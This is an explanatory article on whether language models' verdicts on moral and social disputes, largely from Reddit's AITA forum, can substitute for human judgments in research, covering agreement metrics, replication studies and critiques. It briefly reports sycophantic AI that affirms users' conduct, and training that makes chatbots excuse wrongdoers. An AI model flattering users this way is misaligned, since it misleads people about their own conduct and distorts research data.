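# Can a language model's verdict on a moral or social dispute stand in for human judgment as research data?

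## How a model's verdict becomes research data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. A researcher can use one to collect judgments by giving it a written account of a quarrel, asking who is at fault, and recording the answer. Social scientists used to get such judgments from people, but since about 2023 some have used models instead, mainly because models are faster and cheaper. Whether this is sound depends a good deal on what the researcher claims based on the answers.

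Take a study from October 2026. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, wanted to know whether models judge women more gently than men. They collected 11,270 accounts of real quarrels from an internet forum, each with a narrator and exactly one other party. The model GPT-4o rewrote every account into four versions, covering each combination of a male or female narrator with a male or female opponent, and was to leave the rest of the story alone. Four other models then read all the versions and gave a verdict on the narrator, which makes about 45,000 verdicts per model. The verdicts became the outcome of a regression:

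ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·(narrator is a woman) + β₂·(other party is a woman) + β₃·(both are women) + u

Here p is the probability of the verdict "at fault", p / (1 − p) is the odds of that verdict, and u adjusts for differences between quarrels, since some narrators behave worse than others whatever their gender. For Qwen-32B, β₂ was 1.00, so when the narrator was a man, changing the opponent from a man to a woman multiplied the odds of that verdict by e¹, or about 2.7. For GPT-5 mini, the factor was 9.2. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds in all four models, by 9% to 52%.

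The variable on the left of the equation, the study's measured outcome, is a model's verdict, meaning its categorical judgment on a dispute or an act. A model's verdict is a suitable outcome here because Sharma and colleagues draw conclusions about models. If someone ran the same regression and concluded that *people* blame a narrator more when the injured party is a woman, the arithmetic would be the same, but the conclusion would need the further premise that people's verdicts shift with gender in the way the models' verdicts do.

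Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, used human verdicts instead. They studied the same forum with a similar regression, but their outcome was the verdict commenters wrote, drawn from 126,716 comments by 18,111 people. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender. The researchers used models to extract ages and genders from posts and to sort the posts by topic, but not to decide who was at fault.

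### Participant, annotator, judge

A model serves as a simulated participant when a researcher who wants to know how people would respond asks the model instead. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the common method, in which a prompt lists a person's age, gender and education, presents an experimental scenario, and asks how this type of person would respond. A more elaborate version, the "digital twin", starts from one individual's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. Using a model as a simulated participant involves the strongest claim about people. When no one has answered the study's questions, its conclusions depend entirely on how closely the model's answers resemble those of a population, which the researcher ought to name.

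Annotation means labeling existing texts, such as marking which of 50,000 posts are offensive. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) treat the model as an imperfect instrument that adds to human expertise without replacing it. They tell researchers to check the model's labels against labels that people, ideally experts, have given to part of the material under written rules. Using the model's label implies that a competent reader following those rules would have chosen the same one. It hardly matters who that reader is when the label is "mentions a strike", but it does matter when the label is "offensive" or "at fault", because those labels depend on how people take what they read.

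Annotation is by far the more common of the two uses, at least in leading journals. For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that prompt a model to measure a social concept. They mostly left out papers that study the models themselves. They found 27 papers with 50 such tasks, of which 47 were annotation and three were simulated participants. In 29 of the tasks, the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one, the researchers asked only whether a post was offensive, so the answer depended on how the model interpreted "offensive".

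The remaining use is to have a model score the outcome of an experiment in which people, or other machines, do something under different conditions. This is still annotation, but researchers now use the scores to decide whether a treatment worked and how well. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. Trained human raters had scored the pupils' essays, and the programme's effect on argumentative writing about social studies was 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight models score the same essays under the same rubric. All eight sets of scores showed a positive effect, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, so a team with no human raters would have got the direction right but understated the benefit.

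Sometimes researchers use a language model to judge the output of models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 11 models for advice on personal conflicts and had a language model classify whether each reply affirmed the user's conduct. This is a narrower task than judging the conduct itself. For 2,000 of the conflicts, they already had a human verdict that the user was in the wrong. They also checked the model's classifications for reliability.

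### The forum behind much of the evidence

Those 2,000 conflicts, like the quarrels in the two gender studies, come from r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, a Reddit forum that opened in 2013. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) put the forum's traffic at 2.8 million visitors a week. A user describes a conflict from their own life and asks whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment, and the forum asks them to include a standard label.

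AITA attracts researchers because it offers hundreds of thousands of real disputes with human verdicts attached. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models and found that only 14 used real-life cases, while 37 used artificial dilemmas such as the runaway trolley.

The table lists the five labels and the share of posts that received each one between November 2022 and April 2023. The shares come from the web page *amitheasshole flairs*, which tabulates data from the forum's bot. Moderators decided another 1% of posts manually.

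| Label | Meaning | Share of posts | Usual two-way coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA, "Not the Asshole" | The narrator is not at fault; the other party is | 72% | Not at fault |
| YTA, "You're the Asshole" | The narrator is at fault; the other party is not | 16% | At fault |
| NAH, "No Assholes Here" | Nobody is at fault | 5% | Not at fault |
| ESH, "Everyone Sucks Here" | Both sides are at fault | 4% | At fault |
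| INFO | The post gives too little information to judge | 2% | Left out |

YTA and NTA have "would be" variants for conduct the narrator is only considering. Hou and colleagues merge these variants into the main labels.

A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) explain in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* that the label in the highest-scoring comment counts as the community's official verdict. A bot attaches it to the post after 18 hours. Posts in the bot's data drew an average of 140 comments, and the top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. The official verdict therefore comes from one popular and typically early comment rather than a majority vote, although the two will often agree.

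The label also doesn't record the margin, so a dispute that split the commenters almost evenly gets the same kind of label as one on which they were unanimous. Chen and colleagues recover the split by counting the verdicts in all the comments and taking the minority's share, which ranges from 0 for full consensus to 0.5 for an even division. Contested disputes score near 0.5. Sharma and colleagues removed most of these by keeping only posts with at least 70% agreement on YTA or NTA. This made their experiment on gender cleaner, but it also means we can learn little about hard cases from their sample.

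Such choices change the base rate, the share of cases that receive a given verdict. About 20% of posts have an official label that faults the narrator (YTA or ESH). Among the individual comments that Hou and colleagues analysed, 30% put the narrator at fault. The two samples cover different years, and Hou and colleagues kept only users who had disclosed their age and gender, so several things could explain the gap. Still, a model that faulted a quarter of narrators would seem harsh compared with the official labels but lenient compared with the comments.

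### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Sharma and colleagues checked this by asking each model for five verdicts on every version of 150 posts. On average, between 90 and 99% of the repeats matched the model's majority verdict. A measurement is valid if it measures what the researcher says it measures. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, since a judge who replies "not at fault" to every story is perfectly reliable even though the verdicts don't depend on what happened in the stories.

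Real models can come close to that kind of consistency. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that they almost always made the same choice when tested again. Yet both favoured answers based on their position. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. These two models missed that even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

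The usual way to validate a new instrument is to compare it with an accepted one. For a model's verdicts, the comparison is with a human benchmark, which is the verdicts of a named group of people on the same cases. Snoswell and colleagues found some reference standard in 52 of the 69 papers they examined, and they object that there may be no correct answer to use as a standard on questions where reasonable people differ. This objection has force against using a benchmark to score a model's *moral competence*. It is weaker when the researcher only wants to know how people judge, because the benchmark then has to record their judgments accurately but need not be right about morality.

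How much error a study can tolerate, and of what kind, depends on its downstream estimate, the final figure computed from the verdicts. If a model scores every essay half a point too low, the average is wrong but the difference between treated and untreated pupils is unaffected. If it marks down only the treated pupils, the difference shrinks. In a simulation by Yang and Wang, two annotators distorted the estimate more than a third that was less accurate. The true effect of a drug on reported side effects was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. The least accurate annotator flipped 15% of labels at random, making it 85% accurate, and gave an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the true cases among treated patients and almost none among the rest, which gave 0.37. The last had the reverse pattern and was 93.8% accurate, and it gave 1.43.

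### Three ways to score agreement

Papers report the match between model and human benchmark in several ways, and the choice can make the same model look good or poor.

**Correlation** measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't measure whether the scores are at the same level, so one set can be consistently higher than the other and still correlate well with it. In a small real example from Fang and colleagues, a model and human experts rated how specific ten students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. The model matched the experts three times and scored one point too high the other seven. The correlation works out at 0.69, which many readers would accept, but Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises differences in level, was only 0.22. After Fang and colleagues rewrote the prompt, alpha rose to 0.89. Correlation was also a poor guide in the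 essay trial, where the model that came closest to the original effect had a correlation of 0.65 with the human raters' scores, below the highest model's 0.73.

**Raw agreement** is the percentage of cases on which the model and people give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how well any judge matches people when one verdict is much more common than the other.

**Chance-corrected agreement** removes the matches that the base rates alone would produce. For two judges the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

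κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each judge handed out verdicts at their usual rate but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

An invented example, with a base rate close to AITA's, shows how the measures differ. People and a model judge the same 100 disputes. People find 24 narrators at fault, and the model finds 12 at fault, including 10 of the 24 that people blame.

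| | People: at fault | People: not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: at fault | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Model: not at fault | 14 | 74 | 88 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The two agree on 10 "at fault" cases and 74 "not at fault" cases, so raw agreement is 84%. By chance, both verdicts would be "at fault" in 0.12 × 0.24, or about 3%, of cases and "not at fault" in 0.88 × 0.76, or about 67%. Chance agreement is therefore about 70%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.47. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.51.

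The model's most obvious fault is that it blames narrators half as often as people do, 12% of the time against 24%. A researcher who used it to estimate the human rate would therefore be wrong by a factor of two, despite 84% agreement. None of these figures reveals the fault, but the table does. The model blames 10 of the 24 narrators whom people blame (its sensitivity, 42%) and clears 74 of the 76 whom they clear (its specificity, 97%). Researchers need both rates to correct the model's reported share of blame, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

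A judge that never blames anyone would agree with people on all 76 narrators they cleared, so its raw agreement would be 76% even if it read nothing. Chance agreement would also be 76%, so its kappa would be 0. Kappa shows that this judge does no better than chance, but it can miss large differences in how often models assign blame. A model that blames 40 narrators, including 20 of the 24 whom people blame, would also have a raw agreement of 76%, but its kappa would be 0.46, practically the same as that of the model in the table. The model in the table puts the rate of fault at 12%, while this one puts it at 40% and people put it at 24%. A researcher who wants to estimate that rate therefore has to compare the rates directly.

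Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea as kappa, but it can also handle more than two judges, missing verdicts and ordered scales. With two judges and unordered categories, alpha is close to kappa. For the table above, alpha is 0.46.

Desai and colleagues found that, in practice, social scientists mostly report percent agreement or measures of association such as correlation. Percent agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. On a well-known set of paired chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap may arise because they computed percent agreement only on pairs for which the human raters had a preference.

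Researchers disagree about what a model's close agreement with people justifies. Some treat a model that has matched people in one setting as interchangeable with them in related settings where no human verdicts exist, while others hold that no amount of agreement makes a model's output evidence of human judgment. For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues prefer a middle position, in which the model supplies most of the verdicts and researchers use a sample of human verdicts to correct the estimate.

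## The case for letting models replace human judges

People who favour substitution argue that a language model may have picked up the regularities in how people judge one another, because it learns from an enormous amount of text in which they praise, excuse and condemn each other. A researcher can test this by asking the model and people the same questions. If the answers match closely enough, collecting the human ones again looks like a waste of money. Kurt Gray, a psychologist then at the University of North Carolina, asked in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior*: if a model returns what people return, "do you need to give it to humans anyway?" He answered the objection that models only repeat what they have read by saying that people also take their views from the media, books and their parents, and then apply them to new situations.

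The position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) sets a goal of accurate and verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects.

### A correlation of 0.95

Much of the debate goes back to *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a July 2023 article by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They took moral scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave sixteen of these to GPT-3.5 as examples, then had it rate the other 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation in the human averages.

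The result surprised the researchers, who had doubted that a model could capture human judgments. An older model had reached a correlation of only 0.79, and on the cruder question of whether an act was immoral. In the one dataset that allowed a breakdown, GPT-3.5's correlation with human judgments stayed above 0.93 for each gender and age group. The researchers also checked whether the model had simply memorised the scenarios.

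Dillion and colleagues called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral scenarios might be unusually easy, because so much depends on a few visible features: an intentional act, resulting damage, and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. This matters for quarrels, since people bring many of their disputes to forums like AITA because intuitions compete.

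They also warned that a model approximates the average judgment better than the spread around it, so any one model can stand in for only a single participant. A model would be most accurate for Western English speakers and could not represent people whose cultures are missing from its training text. They expected models to help researchers develop hypotheses, pilot questions and corroborate results from people, but even then they wanted a model's data to shift a researcher's beliefs only slightly.

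GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and a later retest on 60 scenarios again found an almost perfect correlation between model and human ratings, though the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios. The 2023 result mainly explains why people took substitution seriously, and the better evidence for substitution now comes from experiments.

### Predicting what an experiment will find

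To stand in for people in an experiment, a model has to predict not just their ratings but how their answers change when the researcher changes something, which is what studies of blame usually measure. An early test suggested that models gained this ability quickly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models and 119 human experts to forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.87, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

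In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They used GPT-4 to simulate participants in every condition and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted effect.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Memory of published results can't explain this performance, because the correlation stayed high for the many studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments side by side, the correlations for 606 effects were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

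The model was much less accurate about the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, an error that correlation doesn't measure. He also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, so the human forecasts contained information that the model's lacked.

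### The 156 replications

Scenario studies, in which people read a short invented story and respond to it, are the experiments closest to verdicts on disputes. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 such studies with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. *Nature Computational Science* published the paper in 2025.

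Depending on the model, 73 to 81% of main effects replicated, compared with 46 to 63% of interactions. A main effect is the overall influence of one factor, such as whether judges blame a narrator more when the other party is a woman. In an interaction, the influence of one factor depends on another. For example, the other party's gender might matter more when the narrator is a man. The β₃ term in Sharma and colleagues' regression is an interaction. Many of the interesting hypotheses about blame involve interactions, because they concern who gets excused for what, and by whom.

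Defenders can answer that interactions are hard to replicate in human research too. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) tested 133 published findings on media effects and found a wider gap, with the models reproducing 76% of main effects but 27% of interactions. Replications with human participants show a similar pattern, so some of the models' failures may reflect unreliable original findings. Even so, a researcher still can't tell which of a model's interactions to believe.

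The models' effect sizes were again too large. Cui and colleagues measured them with Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation coefficient, and the models' values were roughly two to three times the human ones. An effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.20 in people would be equivalent to one between 0.38 and 0.54 in the models. Where the original study had found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one 68 to 83% of the time.

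Li's explanation, given in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, is that human minds wander while a model, however often one calls it, remains essentially the same respondent. Answers within each group then vary less, and the difference between groups stands out more. The arithmetic is simple. The standardised effect d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups, and with n answers per group the test statistic is

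t = d × √(n / 2)

Suppose a study has two groups of 200 people whose average answers differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect size d is then 0.1 and the t statistic is 1.0, below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. If a model reproduces the same difference in averages with the same sample size, but its answers vary only a third as much, d rises to 0.3 and t to 3.0. The researcher would report a clear effect even though the difference in averages is no larger than it was among people.

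One could see the new effects as an advantage, and Cui and colleagues allow that some may be real effects that noisy human data had hidden. Only a larger human study could show which ones are real. Significance can also come simply from sample size, since a researcher can raise n at will by asking the model again, and the t-statistic grows with n.

Models inflated effects by a factor of about two in one collection of studies and two to three in the other, and replication rates fell for experiments on race, gender and ethics. A researcher therefore can't correct every result by dividing by the same number, and would need human data from similar studies to know what to divide by. According to the Tsinghua article, the team adapted the materials for the models and added explanations where the models had difficulty, so the replication rates partly reflect that work.

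### Cost, repeatability and human noise

The practical arguments are easier to accept. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models label 97,696 posts about the 2024 American election. Each model cost between $0.05 and $8.97 per 1,000 posts, with five yes-or-no labels per post. Five of the models labeled 1,000 posts in under four minutes, and the sixth took half an hour. A crowdworker paid $15 an hour would need nearly eight hours for the same work and cost about $130. At those rates, labeling the whole collection would have cost about $38,000 with three workers per post, compared with about $1,140 for all six models together. Wang and colleagues could afford human labels for only 1,000 posts, about 1% of the total.

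The saving from using a model may not matter much for a small study, but it determines whether a large one happens. Defenders can fairly say that the alternative to 100,000 model verdicts is usually a few hundred human ones, with wide margins of error.

Models also give researchers more control. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that researchers can vary a simulated person's age or personality while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with real recruits. Another team can also check the answers by running the same prompt on the same model, although Bickley warns that companies can change or retire their models without notice. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem if someone keeps a copy.

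Human judgments can also be unreliable as data. Before Wang and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, crowdworkers often neglected the task and marked every category true or every category false. Even careful people get tired, misread things and differ from one another. When the aim is to learn the average judgment, a model that comes close to it can be as accurate as the mean of several human raters. For example, if individual ratings scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean of nine raters will typically miss it by 1.5 / √9, or 0.5 points. A model that also misses by 0.5 points is then as accurate as the mean of those nine raters.

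There is some evidence that models are this good, at least for simple norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 predicted the average American view of everyday behaviour better than the vast majority of individual people, accounting for 89% of the variation. The newer GPT-5 reached 91% but had a larger average error, so a later model isn't automatically better. The comparison with nine raters is also limited because adding people reduces the error, whereas asking the same model again doesn't reduce any consistent bias.

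An economics paper by Luttmer and co-authors extends the comparison from averages to individuals. When people and a model chose between the same stories, the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Knowing the majority view would be enough to produce this result. If 80% of people prefer story A, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks A agrees with 80% of them. If the split is 55 to 45, the figures are 50.5% and 55%. The advantage shrinks toward zero as opinion nears an even split, and a judge that always picks the majority's choice never gives the minority's view.

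### When models agree with one another

The last argument for replacing human judges is that models are consistent with one another, and Wang and colleagues have unusually good data on this. Thirty-four crowdworkers, three to a post, labeled the 1,000 sampled posts for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, using the same definitions as the models. In all five categories, the models agreed with one another more than the people did. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the categories; the first two rows are averages over pairs, and the last is the range across the six models.

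| Who is compared | Conspiracy | Hate speech | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Two crowdworkers | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| One model and the majority of crowdworkers | 0.56–0.62 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.26–0.37 |

A defender would point to the bottom two rows, conspiracy and speculation, where every model matched the human majority better than two people typically matched each other. This supports the models' case, but the comparison makes them look better than it should, because a majority of three is less erratic than any one of its members. A fairer comparison would be with how well a fourth crowdworker matches the same majority.

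The top row shows reliability, but models that learned from overlapping text can agree because they share a mistake. For speculation, kappa was 0.58 between models but never above 0.37 between a model and the human majority. Crowdworkers disagreed with many of the labels that the models agreed on. The definition may be partly to blame, since people and models both had to guess whether a post fit it, and the models' guesses were more alike. It describes unverified claims spread for political advantage and "amplified in ideological echo chambers", which nobody can tell from one post.

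The models may have applied the definition better than the crowdworkers did, but the study has no expert labels against which to check either group. If the research question is what ordinary readers regard as speculation, the crowdworkers' answer is what matters, and the models' agreement with each other is irrelevant.

The human disagreement was partly systematic. Crowdworkers further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post hate speech, and ideology was also associated with use of the speculation label. These differences were small, and only three of the 34 workers were Republicans. Still, an annotator that removes them removes part of what a study of offensiveness might be trying to examine. Wang and colleagues also combined models by majority vote, as others have done with AITA disputes. This generally brought the labels closer to the human majority, but it can't correct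 an error that most of the models share.

### What substitution has to prove

Most of the researchers behind this evidence do not call for replacing human judges entirely. Cui and colleagues write about enriching human studies, and Luttmer and colleagues call model responses a complement to existing methods. Full replacement would require more evidence than these studies provide.

Supporters of replacing human judges with models would have to show that the two agree on the quantity a study reports, such as the rate of blame or the effect of gender. A high correlation across all disputes doesn't establish that. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared how people and five models judged a doctor who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. The models largely reproduced the human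 ranking of the doctor's character across the versions of the story. But people rated the doctor's wish to help others no higher when the doctor reported the fraud, while every model rated it higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale. A researcher who used the models to study why people admire whistleblowers would have reported a motive that the human data don't support.

The agreement would also have to hold in cases nobody has checked. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a forecast, which predicts a countable outcome that hasn't happened yet, from a measurement of something that exists now. The *Nature* study tested forecasts, and researchers could compare them with human results to find the inaccurate ones. Once model verdicts replace human ones, there are no human results to compare them with, so the evidence has to come from earlier tests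 on similar material. American survey experiments are rather different from family quarrels and insults. AITA is closer, but its posts and verdicts have been public for years, and a model may have been trained on them.

A convincing test would therefore use new disputes, with human verdicts the model could not have seen. Before the test, the researcher would state how far the model's estimate could differ from the human one without changing the study's conclusion, and the model would have to stay within that margin.

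## The case that models cannot replace human judges

Even if a model passed such a test, some critics would still object to leaving people out of the next study. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) replied to Dillion and colleagues in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They accept that a correlation of 0.95 is impressive but argue that people remain indispensable.

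Critics argue that none of the three uses Dillion and colleagues proposed for models would replace human participants. Researchers develop hypotheses before they recruit participants, and they can't use a model to corroborate human data without having the human data. Piloting seems a better candidate for replacement. But one purpose of a pilot is to find questions that people misread, and a model that processes text very well won't misread them.

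### When the model's verdict is a surprise

The critics' main argument concerns a new moral story on which nobody has collected human judgments. If the model's verdict is surprising, some people might really judge the story that way. But the model might also have reacted to an irrelevant feature of the prompt, or the story might be too unlike its training data. The researcher can't tell which from the output, and so has to ask people. An expected verdict raises less doubt, but the researcher also learns less from it.

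The best reply is that a model's past record can tell us how far to trust a surprise. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that most people would blame the narrator of a certain story. On earlier stories the model has matched the majority 90% of the time, whichever way the majority went. If the model now returns "at fault", the probability that most people would agree is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

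If the model's record were 99%, the probability would be 0.92. So Harding and colleagues go too far when they say such a verdict can't be assessed without further human data. But the record has to come from stories of the same kind. A model can score 90% overall by getting the obvious cases right, and researchers have the fewest human verdicts on surprising cases.

Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answers can reasonably shift a researcher's beliefs slightly, but they note that many sources of information can do this without counting as experimental data. Models' later success at forecasting experimental results doesn't overcome this objection, because nobody publishes experts' forecasts as experimental results either.

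### Average, explanation, substitute

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*), the psychologist Lin (2024) identifies six fallacies behind the idea that models can replace human participants. Three of them matter most for moral verdicts.

One mistake is to treat the model as an average human. Companies build models to be accurate and helpful, and often to outperform people, not to be typical. The training text also overrepresents some groups, and further training on human feedback moves the model's answers away from that text. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study in which this kind of training made models worse at imitating people, and the effect grew from one model generation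 to the next.

Suppose a father reads his teenage daughter's diary and asks whether he was wrong. Most readers might blame him outright. A chatbot trained to be considerate might reply that he acted out of worry and that nobody is at fault. A researcher who recorded this as the typical reader's view would be recording an effect of the training. The reply to this objection is that researchers can measure how close a model's verdicts are to the average human judgment, as they did in the studies of moral scenarios and everyday norms. That answers Lin where such measurements exist, but the results don't automatically carry over to the next model or to another kind of dispute.

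A related mistake is to treat alignment as explanation, inferring from matching answers that the model and people reach them in the same way. Lin compares the two to digital and mechanical clocks, which tell the same time by different mechanisms. Suppose people and a model both blame a man who left his wife's birthday dinner to take a work call. People may blame him because he had promised not to take calls. The model may return "at fault" because stories about abandoned birthday dinners usually end with that verdict. If the promise is removed from the story, people become more lenient but the model's verdict doesn't change. An experimenter relying on the model would wrongly conclude that promises don't affect people's judgments.

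Lin's substitution fallacy is using model data as primary evidence about people. Researchers cannot assume that a model's answers represent a given group, so they must check them against human answers before generalising to that group. The model can still be useful once they have those human answers, because a small human sample can be used to check a much larger set of model verdicts. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) make this case in *Large Language Models* and conclude that simulated participants can amplify a sample of human responses but not fully replace it.

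### Thirty scenarios with new meanings

If models respond to typical wording while people respond to what happened, their judgments should differ when a scenario's events change but most of its words stay the same. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by rewording 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used. In one, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". In another, they changed a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners into one to release rightfully convicted prisoners.

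The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, rated both sets ten times each after seeing some examples with ratings. CENTAUR is a version of the Llama model that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They had presented it as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in words.

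People's average rating in the beard case rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. In the prisoners case, the human average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while the model's stayed at about 3.8. The model did respond to some changes. When traps for stray cats became traps for rats, its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, though the human average rose more, from −2.78 to 1.24.

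| Rater | Average shift after rewording, in points | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Training on millions of human responses made CENTAUR hardly any better than plain Llama. Schröder and colleagues also compared how closely ratings of the reworded items followed ratings of the originals, for people and for each model. Both GPT models differed clearly from people, but the differences for Llama and CENTAUR were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Llama and CENTAUR did differ from people in a further test, in which separate lines for people and the model predicted the reworded items' ratings from the original ones significantly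 better than a single line for both.

Noise in the human averages can't explain the drop. Roughly 187 people rated each version, and their ratings had a standard deviation of a little over 2 points, so each average has a standard error of about 0.16. The original scenarios, however, were an unusually easy test, because every one had a human average either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A judge that only sorted them into good acts and bad acts, and gave every act in a group the same rating, would have correlated with the human averages at 0.99. Many of the reworded scenarios have averages between those values, where sorting into two groups isn't enough.

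Some of the new versions are also odd, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and resemble few real disputes. Yet real verdicts often depend on a single detail, such as whether money was a gift or a loan. A more serious limit is that all four models are older and far weaker than those of late 2026, which may well detect a swapped word.

Schröder and colleagues therefore also make an argument about training that doesn't depend on these four models. A model learns from sequences of text, so it should do well on similar text. But it may not do well on a situation whose *meaning* is new, and researchers run experiments to learn about new situations. Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input.

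Neither argument rules out that a model could match human judgment in a limited field. Someone who studies family quarrels doesn't need a model that matches people on every possible input, and GPT-4's forecasts held up on unpublished experiments. But researchers still have the problem of knowing beforehand where the limits of that field are.

### Old opinions and familiar questions

A model's training data stop at some date. Harding and colleagues describe the output as a snapshot of average moral opinion over a past period, but opinion keeps changing, sometimes as fast as American attitudes toward LGBT issues did in the 2000s. A researcher might want to know whether people have become more willing to excuse adults who cut off contact with their parents. If the researcher gave the same model the same disputes in 2024 and 2026, its verdicts would not change, even if public opinion had.

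Using a newer model for the later year doesn't solve this. The two models differ in size, training method and what their developers rewarded, as well as in the date of their data, and any of these differences could shift the verdicts. Lin adds that if researchers use model output in place of human answers, old views can return as apparently new evidence. The delay may do little harm in a study of settled opinion, but it prevents researchers from observing how opinion changes.

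Training on past data causes a different problem when the data include the test itself. Ludwig and colleagues call the condition that rules this out "no training leakage". If a model was trained on the scenarios researchers use to check it, but not on those they later use it to judge, the check will overstate its accuracy. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one, an early version of the *Nature* study of survey experiments, used new scenarios.

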